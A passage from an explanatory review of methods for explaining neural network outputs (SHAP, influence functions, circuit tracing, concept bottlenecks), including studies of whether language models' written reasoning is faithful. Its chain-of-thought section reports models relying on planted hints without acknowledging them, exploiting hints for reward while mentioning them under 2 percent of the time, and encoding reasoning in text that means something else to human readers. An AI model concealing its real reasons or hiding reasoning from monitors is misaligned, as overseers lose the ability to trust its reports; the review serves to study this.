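| Experience, earlier application, exam | Exam |

The exam gets 4/6 of the credit, and the earlier application and the work experience get 1/6 each. The shares add up to 1, the difference between admission (1) and rejection (0). Averaging over orders also avoids the problem that weights of evidence have when findings depend on one another.

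But the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline applicant had passed the exam and was otherwise the same, the exam would get no credit and the other two features would get half each, even though Greg couldn't have got in without the exam. Users of SHAP usually average over many baselines from the training data, which makes the choice of baseline less arbitrary but doesn't remove it.

The shares are also easy to misread, because a positive share does not guarantee that removing the input would change the output. Work experience, for example, has a share of 1/6, but Greg would have got in without it. Similarly, deleting a digestive diagnosis that has a positive share in Delphi-2M might not lower the estimated cancer risk.

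#### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such misreadings are not confined to unusual cases. The results cover every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own function.

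The drug network from an earlier section predicts a benefit of 0 for no drug and 0.5 for a dose of 1.5, and its prediction falls as the dose rises from there. With no drug as the baseline and only one feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution at 0.5. A second model that multiplies every dose by one third makes the same two predictions, so its attribution is also 0.5, but its prediction rises with the dose. Someone who knows only the attribution can't tell whether a slightly higher dose would raise or lower the prediction.

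Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near an input and any attribution, some model has both that behaviour and that attribution. The model need only be flexible enough to behave differently farther from the input, as ReLU networks are, and the baseline must include some values outside the input's neighbourhood. Under these conditions, no test that uses only the attribution can be guaranteed to predict how the output responds to changes in a feature better than random guessing.

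This is a worst-case result over all models of a certain richness, so attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of pictures. They used the attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Three methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, including the slope of the output, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on pictures.

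Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. Their results imply that this inference is not reliable in general.

The theorem is stated for continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to features with more than a few distinct values, so it doesn't directly cover a diagnosis that is either present or absent. Greg's work experience shows that attributions can mislead for such two-valued features too.

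They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. Suppose someone suspects that an X-ray classifier relies on ten pixels where a hospital's watermark appears. If the limit on how fast the output can change with the input is known, about 20,000 runs can detect a meaningful dependence more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. A doctor who tests Delphi-2M by deleting the digestive diagnoses should try them separately as well as together, in case any one of them is enough.

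A Shapley value can suggest an operative reason, but an intervention has to confirm it. It doesn't establish a supporting reason, because the method gives credit to any input that changes the output. For example, hospital entries get credit even if they raise a predicted risk only because of gaps in the database.

### Tracing an output to training examples

Influence functions trace an output to the training data by estimating how it would change if researchers removed one example and retrained the network. Deleting a term from Domingos's sum over past examples can't show this change.

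Suppose a model predicts the same number w for everyone, and its training answers are 2, 4 and 9. With half the squared error as the loss, training sets w to the average, which is 5. Without the 9, w would be 3. The influence estimate approximates this change without retraining, using the slope and curvature of the loss at w = 5. The slope of the removed example's loss is 5 − 9, or −4. The curvature of the average loss is 1, and there are three examples, so the estimated change in w is −4/(1 × 3), or −1.33. The true change is −2. The estimate improves with more data and would be off by only 0.1 percent with 1,000 examples.

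With many weights, the slopes become gradients, and the influence of a training example z on the loss for a query z′ is proportional to:

∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and H, the Hessian, is a table of the loss's curvature for every pair of weights. A positive score means removing the example would make the model do worse on the query. For Delphi-2M's 2.2 million weights, the table would have nearly 5 trillion entries, so researchers approximate it.

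The influence function formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks rarely meet this condition, and the usual mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that in practice, influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman response instead of the effect of retraining. This response is roughly the result of continuing training from the current weights with less emphasis on the example and a penalty for moving far from those weights.

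Redundancy causes a different problem. If the network learned the same pattern from 50 patients, removing any one of them might not change the prediction. Each would then have an influence near zero, although together they account for the prediction. This resembles Greg's case, where either of two characteristics was enough on its own.

#### Whether the influential examples are the right ones

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest networks it had been used on before had 300 million. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attributed the poor results to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty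 about whether training had converged, and the definition of influence functions itself, because a change in a model's weights need not change its behaviour.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked the results by retraining. They searched a corpus for sentences with a particular grammatical feature, such as the reflexive in "The boy hurt himself", and removed all they could find. They trained one small language model on the full corpus and another on what was left, and kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, where the removed sentences had evidently made the difference. Then they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences for each question were among those removed.

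| What the question tested | Share of the top ten from the removed group (best result) |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on a mixed corpus | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

BM25, an ordinary keyword search, found the right sentences every time for reflexives. The figures in the table also come from a favourable set-up, in which the researchers compared each sentence's influence on the correct answer with its influence on a wrong one. A user who doesn't know which answer is correct can't make this comparison. For two of the four grammatical features, including reflexives, influence on the correct answer alone was not enough to find the right sentences.

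Many of the other sentences in the top ten were more loosely relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" pairs "boy" with "his", though it contains no reflexive. Such results are hard to call mistakes, since a model may well learn grammar from indirect evidence.

Facts were harder to trace. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, for example Paris but not France, and 19 percent mentioned both. Even retraining was inconclusive. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they found that mentioned both halves, and many that mentioned only one, but the retrained model's accuracy on facts that the corpus supported fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The model could presumably still get many of the answers from related facts or by guessing the most common ones.

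These were small models, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and researchers can't check the largest models by repeated retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact ranked among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. For large models, a list of influential documents is therefore a starting point for investigation, but weak evidence of where an answer came from.

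Even a perfect list of influential training examples wouldn't answer the doctor's question. A network doesn't use its training examples when it makes a prediction, so they are causes of its weights, not operative reasons for the output. An influential past patient may still lead the doctor to a supporting reason, but that depends on the earlier question of how the two patients are alike.

### Treating neurons as reasons

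In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) look for reasons among a network's activations. They build on Leitgeb's theory, in which a reason is a list of numbers that shifts probabilities, and reasons are combined by adding them.

To apply the theory, the researchers choose a set of sample inputs with known labels. A neuron's reasons vector is the list of its activations on all of these samples. If b(w) is the prior probability of sample w and r(w) is the neuron's activation on it, the updated probability of a proposition A is:

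new b(A) = (sum of e^r(w) × b(w) over the samples where A is true) / (the same sum over all samples)

The strength of the neuron as a reason for A is:

½ × log((new odds of A) / (old odds of A))

This strength is half the weight of evidence, calculated with natural logarithms. A positive strength means that the neuron is evidence for A, and a negative one means that it is evidence against A.

Here is an invented example with four equally probable pictures.

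| Picture | Shows a 3? | Activation | e^activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2 | 7.39 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 2.72 |
| 3 | No | 1 | 2.72 |
| 4 | No | 0 | 1.00 |

The pictures of a 3 account for 10.11 of the total 13.83, so the probability that the picture shows a 3 rises from 50 to 73 percent. The odds rise from 1 to 2.72, so the strength is ½ × log 2.72, or 0.5.

#### What the interventions showed

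Hornischer and Leitgeb first tried this on LeNet, a classic network for recognizing handwritten digits, which they had trained to over 99 percent accuracy. They calculated strengths from 1,024 test pictures. Then, for each picture of a digit, they reset 20 of the 128 neurons in a hidden layer, choosing those that counted most strongly against that digit. The network's answer changed every time for every digit except 1.

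Steering the network towards a chosen digit was harder. On pictures of other digits, resetting the 20 neurons that most strongly supported the chosen digit worked about 60 percent of the time for seven of the ten digits. Adding a term to the training loss that rewarded strong reasons raised the success rate to between 60 and 80 percent for all ten.

In another test, a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91.2 percent accuracy. Changing ten of the 896 activations in its last layer flipped 97.9 percent of its correct "positive" answers and 98.6 percent of its correct "negative" ones.

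These success rates are high, but the interventions were large. To flip a positive answer, the researchers replaced each of the five activations most favourable to it with its average minus five times its current value. If the average and current value were both 1, the activation would become −4. The researchers do not report making equally large changes to randomly chosen neurons. With only two possible answers, simply damaging the calculation might also flip many of them. Steering towards a chosen digit is better evidence, because random damage would rarely produce the intended one of ten digits.

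#### What the definition excludes

Any list of activations is a reasons vector, so even an untrained network has reasons in this sense. The definition excludes very little, because every neuron whose activation varies across samples is a reason for some proposition. A neuron with the same activation on every sample has a strength of zero for every proposition, and strength is undefined for propositions that are certain or impossible.

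The experimenter also has to supply the propositions. In the four-picture example, the odd-numbered pictures have activations of 2 and 1, and the even-numbered ones have activations of 1 and 0. The neuron therefore speaks for "the picture has an odd number" with a strength of 0.5, the same as for "the picture shows a 3". A larger sample would make such coincidences less likely for any proposition chosen in advance. But if a neuron's activation varies, someone can look at the activations first and define a proposition that is true only of the samples where they are high, and the neuron will speak for it strongly. The formula does not distinguish the digit, which matters to the network's task, from an arbitrary collection of pictures.

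A hidden neuron's strength as a reason also depends on its scale. In a ReLU network, we can double a neuron's activation on every input and halve the weights that lead out of it without changing any of the network's outputs. In the example, the activations become 4, 2, 2 and 0, and the strength for "the picture shows a 3" doubles from 0.5 to 1.

A neuron's strength is the same whichever picture the network is classifying, because the vector covers all the samples. It describes what the neuron's activation generally goes with. The interventions connect this to particular outputs, so they provide most of the evidence that a neuron is an operative reason. Whether the neuron is also a supporting reason depends on how well the samples represent the world. If the labels are right and new pictures resemble the old ones, a neuron that is more active on pictures of a 3 provides evidence of a 3.

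### Tracing the steps inside a language model

A list of influential neurons doesn't show how one step leads to the next. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed a method for tracing these steps in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They first build a replacement model. A language model alternates between attention, which moves information between words, and MLPs, which process it at each word. The replacement model keeps the attention but swaps the MLPs for transcoders, networks trained to give the same outputs using parts that are easier to interpret. There are many of these parts, called features, but only a few are active at a time, so researchers can try to work out what each one responds to.

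For a given prompt, the method then draws an attribution graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible next words. Each arrow shows how much one node contributes directly to another. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that these contributions are simple to calculate because the method freezes the attention patterns and certain other quantities at their values for that prompt, which makes every remaining step linear. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and an effective weight of 0.5 on the next feature contributes exactly 1 to it.

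Transcoders imitate the MLPs imperfectly, so the method adds error nodes that supply the difference between their outputs. The replacement then behaves identically to the original, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the prompt in question, because the errors differ from one prompt to the next. Researchers cannot inspect error nodes as they can features, so influence that flows through these nodes remains unexplained.

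An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening on the model. The open library *circuit-tracer* lets a user set a feature to any value and observe how the output changes. If the graph shows that the answer depended on a feature, turning that feature off should change the answer as the graph predicts. A graph that passes such tests comes closer to giving an operative reason than anything else in this section, because it shows the intermediate steps as well as the inputs that mattered.

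#### How much remains unexplained

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that attribution graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures how partial they are with two scores. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes through no error node. In a test on 100 prompts, the best of four transcoder designs scored 0.90 on completeness but 0.62 on replacement.

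The second score is lower because losses accumulate along a path. If a tenth of the influence at every step came from error nodes, only 59 percent would get through five steps without passing through one. So most of the influence on any single step may be open to inspection while nearly 40 percent of the influence from prompt to answer passes through error nodes, which are opaque.

The scores also leave out two difficulties. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to that word. The graph may also be too tangled to understand, even if every path can be inspected. According to Knowledge Atlas, an online collection of research notes, Anthropic's method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. That figure is a rough guide at best, because it dates from 2025 and comes from a second-hand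 summary.

Work in 2026 has mostly extended the method to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that takes in pictures as well as text, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph. *DifFRACT* applies it to FLUX.1[schnell], which generates images. It tests the method by replacing all 32 of the targeted MLPs at once and generating images for 512 prompts. The images were qualitatively the same as the original model's, though not identical. This is a demanding test because it leaves out the error nodes, which would have corrected the replacements' errors. Two models can produce similar images by different steps, though, so the result supports the graphs but doesn't prove that they are correct.

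Someone also has to say what each feature stands for, and Wentworth's doubts about variable names apply to these labels too. Suppose researchers traced Delphi-2M's high cancer estimate to a feature they labelled "disease of the digestive tract". They would have to check that it responds to digestive diagnoses in general and not, for instance, to any diagnosis made in hospital. If it responded to any hospital diagnosis, the feature would still explain the high estimate, but it would also give them good grounds to distrust that estimate.

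## Reasons that a language model states for itself

Most people who use a language model can't trace its features, but they can ask it to write out its reasons. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out steps first and then answers. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length, usually in a separate thinking text. In a post hoc explanation, the model answers first and then gives its reasons. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) notes that either kind can be unfaithful to how the model reached its output.

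A language model computes each new word from all the text so far, so it matters whether the model states its reasons before or after its answer. Steps written before the answer are part of the input that produces it, so they can be among the reasons that actually influenced it. An explanation written afterwards can't have influenced the answer. It can still be faithful, but only if it depends on the activations that led to the answer, which remain available to the attention layers while the model writes the explanation.

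Training on human text doesn't ensure that the reasons a model states are the ones that produced its answer, because this training rewards whatever explanation a person would probably have written. People who explain a diagnosis of pneumonia often mention a shadow on the lung, so a model trained on their explanations will tend to mention one too, whether or not a shadow played any part in its answer. The same applies when a model describes itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that the training data include demonstrations of introspection, which a model can imitate without examining anything inside itself.

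### The cue test

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model to give an answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask the model a question, then repeat the question with a cue that points to a different, wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the cue.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models difficult reasoning tasks with cues that pointed to a particular answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert systematically influenced the models, but their written reasoning did not mention the cues. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another version, in which the correct answer to every example in the prompt was listed first, and the models then favoured the first option.

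Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). By Young's account, they put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Further training that rewarded correct outcomes raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. When such training led a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

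When Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, a reader learns little about whether the hint changed the answer. Suppose she initially thinks there is an even chance that it did. The probability that the reasoning omits the hint is 0.75 if the hint changed the answer and at most 1 if it didn't. By Bayes's rule, the odds that the hint changed the answer fall from 1 to no less than 0.75, so the probability is still at least 43 percent.

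#### The 2026 measurements

Young repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models with 498 questions. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7 percent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For the DeepSeek model, the calculation above would give a probability of about 9 percent instead of 43. The number of parameters active for each word explained little of the variation in this rate between models.

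Young also used a second classifier, which searched the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only reasoning that contained none of them to a panel of three language models.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
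| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two classifiers disagree most about the hint that gives a professor's opinion. Presumably, the reasoning often mentions the opinion but then presents the answer as the result of independent argument, so the reader doesn't learn that the hint made the difference. Young compared the classifiers only with each other, not with human judgments, so the exact rates are uncertain.

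Acknowledgment rates also depend on the wording of the hints. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 percent of the time in Young's test, compared with 39 percent in the test by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. In a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, the same model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time.

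Users who see only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5 percent of thinking texts but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning.

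In the cue test, some answers will change to match the hint by chance, because adding almost any text to a prompt can change some answers. A model that switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint is therefore not always concealing a reason. The test also checks only one planted reason, so a model could acknowledge the hint and still misdescribe everything else that affected its answer.

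*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions, without planting cues. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then also answer yes to the reverse question, with a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and a general tendency to answer yes would explain both answers better than either argument does. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

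Written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it isn't fully faithful. Young summarizes an argument by Baker and colleagues that an overseer needs only text that correlates with dangerous behaviour. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

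### How a model adds 36 and 59

Cue tests compare a model's stated reason with an influence that researchers planted. In a few cases, researchers have compared a stated reason with the steps they found by circuit tracing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the sum, while another computes its last digit exactly. For example, if the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15, the answer must be 95.

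When asked how it got 95, the model described the method children learn at school. You add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is a good supporting reason, since it proves the answer is right and anyone can check it. But the researchers found no sign that the model had carried a 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding because its training text doesn't show how to add in a single pass through a network.

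Circuit tracing misses part of the computation, so it can't completely rule out a carrying step there. But the paths it did find are enough to produce the answer, and the stated method leaves out the estimate.

The same research describes three pieces of written reasoning that could look equally sound to a reader. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its written steps were faithful. They included the square root of 64, and the researchers found features for that intermediate step. When the model had to find the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they supplied a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it, writing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result.

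### Whether a model can report its own states

Even if the model had carried the 1, its description of doing so would have been a poor report, because it would probably have given the same description however it had added the numbers. Lindsey requires a report of an internal state to be accurate and to depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence must also run through the model's internals. A model that infers its state from its own earlier text doesn't qualify, because anyone else could read the same text. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own before putting it into words. Lindsey tests this last requirement only indirectly.

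To create a known internal state, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a comparison text. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking it whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 immediately said it did and linked the thought to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything it could have inferred this from. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected concepts about 20 percent of the time. Lindsey warns that the models may make up further details, such as a description of the thought as overly intense.

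A model's report can depend on an internal state, as Lindsey's criteria require, and still give the wrong reason for an output. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional, even though he had inserted it in both cases.

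*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied how models detect injected concepts. In Gemma3-27B, an open Google model, some features respond to the injected pattern and suppress others that would produce the answer "no". The model lacked this mechanism before post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it claimed to detect a thought about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. After post-training, it made no false claims but detected only 10.8 percent of injected concepts in one setting. Removing the activations associated with refusing requests raised detection to 63.8 percent and false claims to 7.3 percent. So a model may fail to report a state even when it has a mechanism for detecting it.

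Detecting a foreign pattern is far from explaining an ordinary answer. Some studies come closer by testing whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer of its behaviour lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model predicted this behaviour better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's judgments matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

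*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested explanations by using them to predict what a model would do. Predictions were better with the model's own explanation than with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This held for every model family tested, including one whose models don't write reasoning first. The study acknowledges that better predictions alone don't show that an explanation contains the true criteria. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

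Training can improve a model's explanations of its own behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* found that after such training, a model's explanations followed later changes in its behaviour, even though the explanations it was trained on stayed the same. A model that had only memorized those explanations would have kept describing its old behaviour.

### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) suggests why models may be able to report some of their processing but not the rest. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later. They averaged this over 1,000 texts to find a pattern of activation for each word. The patterns active at any moment give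 a list of words the model is inclined to use if the occasion arises.

These patterns affect both what a model reports and how it reasons silently. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the pattern for "soccer" was active, and swapping it for "rugby" changed the reported sport to rugby. In another test, the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The sentence didn't name the animal, but the pattern for "spider" was active, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time.

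The patterns account for at most about 10 percent of the variation in a model's activations, and much of the model's behaviour doesn't depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues showed this using passages in Spanish, by swapping the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Output before the swap | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
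| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted switches languages | Yes | Yes |

The model's report of the language thus depended on a representation that did not affect the language it wrote in. The researchers found the same with line lengths. A model can break lines at the right width without activating any number patterns. When they asked how long a line was, number patterns appeared, and changing them changed the stated length from 46 to 65. Changing them while the model was continuing the text did not move the line break.

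These tests used only eight and eleven passages, but they suggest how a model could sincerely misreport its addition. If the paths that estimate the sum and find the last digit never activate the patterns the model uses for reports, its explanation of how it added must come from something else. Swaps of number words often failed, as expected if the model handles small numbers without these patterns. But Gurnee and colleagues caution that their method may have missed how the model represents such numbers, and it can find only concepts that correspond to a single token.

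### When the written steps do the work

A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before it produces a word. Some problems fit within this limit. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, Gurnee and colleagues found the pattern for 21 at one depth, 42 several layers later and 49 near the end. For a much longer calculation, the model would run out of layers unless it wrote down intermediate results and used them as input for the next step. If it gets such a problem right, it probably used the written text to do part of the calculation.

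In an ablation experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active patterns from a range of a language model's layers at each word, except those for words the model was about to write. The model then did much worse on questions that required unstated intermediate steps. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, its performance fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers conclude that by writing out the steps, the model did work that it would otherwise have had to do internally.

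Researchers can also test this by changing the text. Lanham and colleagues, whose 2023 work Young describes, cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the text varied widely between tasks. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. In these cases, the original steps may have been correct but unnecessary.

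Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode the reasoning they rely on in text that means something else to a human reader. In a more secure approach, by Lyu and colleagues, the model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program produces the answer. The program is therefore certain to be an operative reason for the answer. But it doesn't explain why the model translated the question that way, so a doctor would still have to check that the program was about her patient's problem.

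### When a stated reason is evidence of the operative one

A model's stated reason is evidence of what produced its output to the extent that the model would have been less likely to state it if something else had produced the output. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence, as it does for a medical test. The model would probably have claimed to carry the 1 whatever method it used, so the ratio for that claim is close to 1. A fluent description of a mass on a scan is also weak evidence that the mass led to the output, because models describe masses even when they are given no scan.

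An unexpected or unflattering reason is usually better evidence of how the model reached its answer. People rarely justify an answer by saying they saw it in the grading key, so a model that gives this reason is unlikely to be imitating a standard explanation, and the reader can check whether the prompt contains the key. The reader learns less from a conventional reason unless someone has tested whether it affects the answer.

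Suppose a medical language model writes that a patient's digestive diagnoses point to pancreatic cancer, then gives a high estimate of her risk. Researchers could change that sentence and let the model continue. If the estimate falls, the sentence helped to produce it. If it doesn't fall, the diagnoses may still have mattered, because the model can also use them directly from the patient's record. The researchers would need to change the record too, both alone and together with the sentence.

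When a model explains an estimate after giving it, editing the explanation can't affect the estimate. To test the explanation, researchers would have to change the internal state it describes and see whether both the estimate and the explanation changed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a related standard, that the decision and the report should share part of their computation.

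No language model could meet this standard when explaining an estimate from Delphi-2M, because a different network computed the estimate. The explanation could make an analysis such as SHAP values easier to read, but it would give the doctor no additional evidence of what raised or lowered the estimate.

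## Systems built to predict through explicit hypotheses

Designers can avoid the need for a separate explanation by building a system that computes its output from something a person can read, such as a list of findings or a short program.

### Naming the findings first

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two stages. The first stage is a network that takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and gives a score between 0 and 1 to each concept on a fixed list, which might include "mass" and "fluid". The second stage predicts the diagnosis from these scores alone. People have to label each training image with the concepts it shows as well as the right diagnosis.

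A doctor who learns that a high score for "mass" led to the diagnosis can look for the mass on the X-ray. If there isn't one, she can set the score to 0 and have the second stage recalculate the diagnosis. Delphi-2M offered no such way to remove a reason.

#### Leakage

The scores may carry more information than their names suggest, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose the first stage gives masses with ragged edges a score of 0.9 and smooth ones 0.6, although the list has no concept for edges. The second stage could learn to predict cancer whenever the score is above 0.75. When a patient has a smooth, harmless mass, the model correctly predicts no cancer. If a radiologist then confirms that there is a mass and sets the mass score to its true value of 1, the model wrongly predicts cancer, because her correction erased the information about the edge.

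*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a stricter design, the hard bottleneck, which rounds every score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. The second stage would then receive the same scores for both masses. Rounding reduces leakage but lowers accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), hard bottlenecks started out far less accurate than less strict models and improved much more slowly when users corrected only a few concepts, but they did well once users had corrected a large share.

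Other researchers accept some leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that users can still correct a leaky model if a correction leaves the leaked information intact and each concept's own information stays in its own score. But in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that however close a model comes to meeting a formal version of these conditions, correcting its concepts can increase the loss by any amount.

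They also measured the problem on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with concepts such as "has hooked beak". Their models passed some unlabelled activations to the second stage along with the concept scores. They trained three versions of the model for each of 80 sets of 50 concepts. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. The second version was also trained to predict well after all 50 were corrected, and correcting them reduced its average loss by 0.0019.

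Few users would check 50 concepts, so Verghese and colleagues also simulated making the corrections one at a time in 512 random orders. In 91.2 percent of the orders, the second version at some point did worse than with no corrections. For the third version, they added a penalty for any correction that increased the loss. The share of orders in which the model at some point did worse than with no corrections fell to 51.4 percent, and the largest increase in loss along the way fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004 on average. All three versions identified about 78 percent of the birds correctly, although the third version's concept scores were slightly less accurate than the first's.

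Correcting one error in a patient's record can also make an explicit calculation less accurate, if that error had been cancelling out another. But these losses are averages over many pictures, so they reflect more than isolated accidents. Verghese and colleagues suggest that a correction can create a combination of concept scores and unlabelled activations that never occurred in training. The second stage still returns an answer for that combination, as the drug network did for a dose of 10.

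A model can have little leakage without relying on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated leakage as how much more information predicted concepts carry about the answer than their true values do. One of four designs scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the picture instead of from its concepts.

### Simple facts in between

A concept bottleneck has to be part of a network's design from the start, whereas McMillan (2020), in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, looks for a readable intermediate fact in a network that has already been trained. The term "interpolant" comes from logic. If a statement A implies a statement B, a Craig interpolant is a statement I that follows from A, implies B, and uses only terms that A and B share. For example, "it rained and the cat is asleep" implies "it rained or the sprinkler ran". The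 interpolant is "it rained", which leaves out the cat because it has no bearing on the conclusion.

McMillan replaces implication with high probability. I is a Bayesian interpolant between A and B if:

P(I | A) ≥ α and P(B | I) ≥ α

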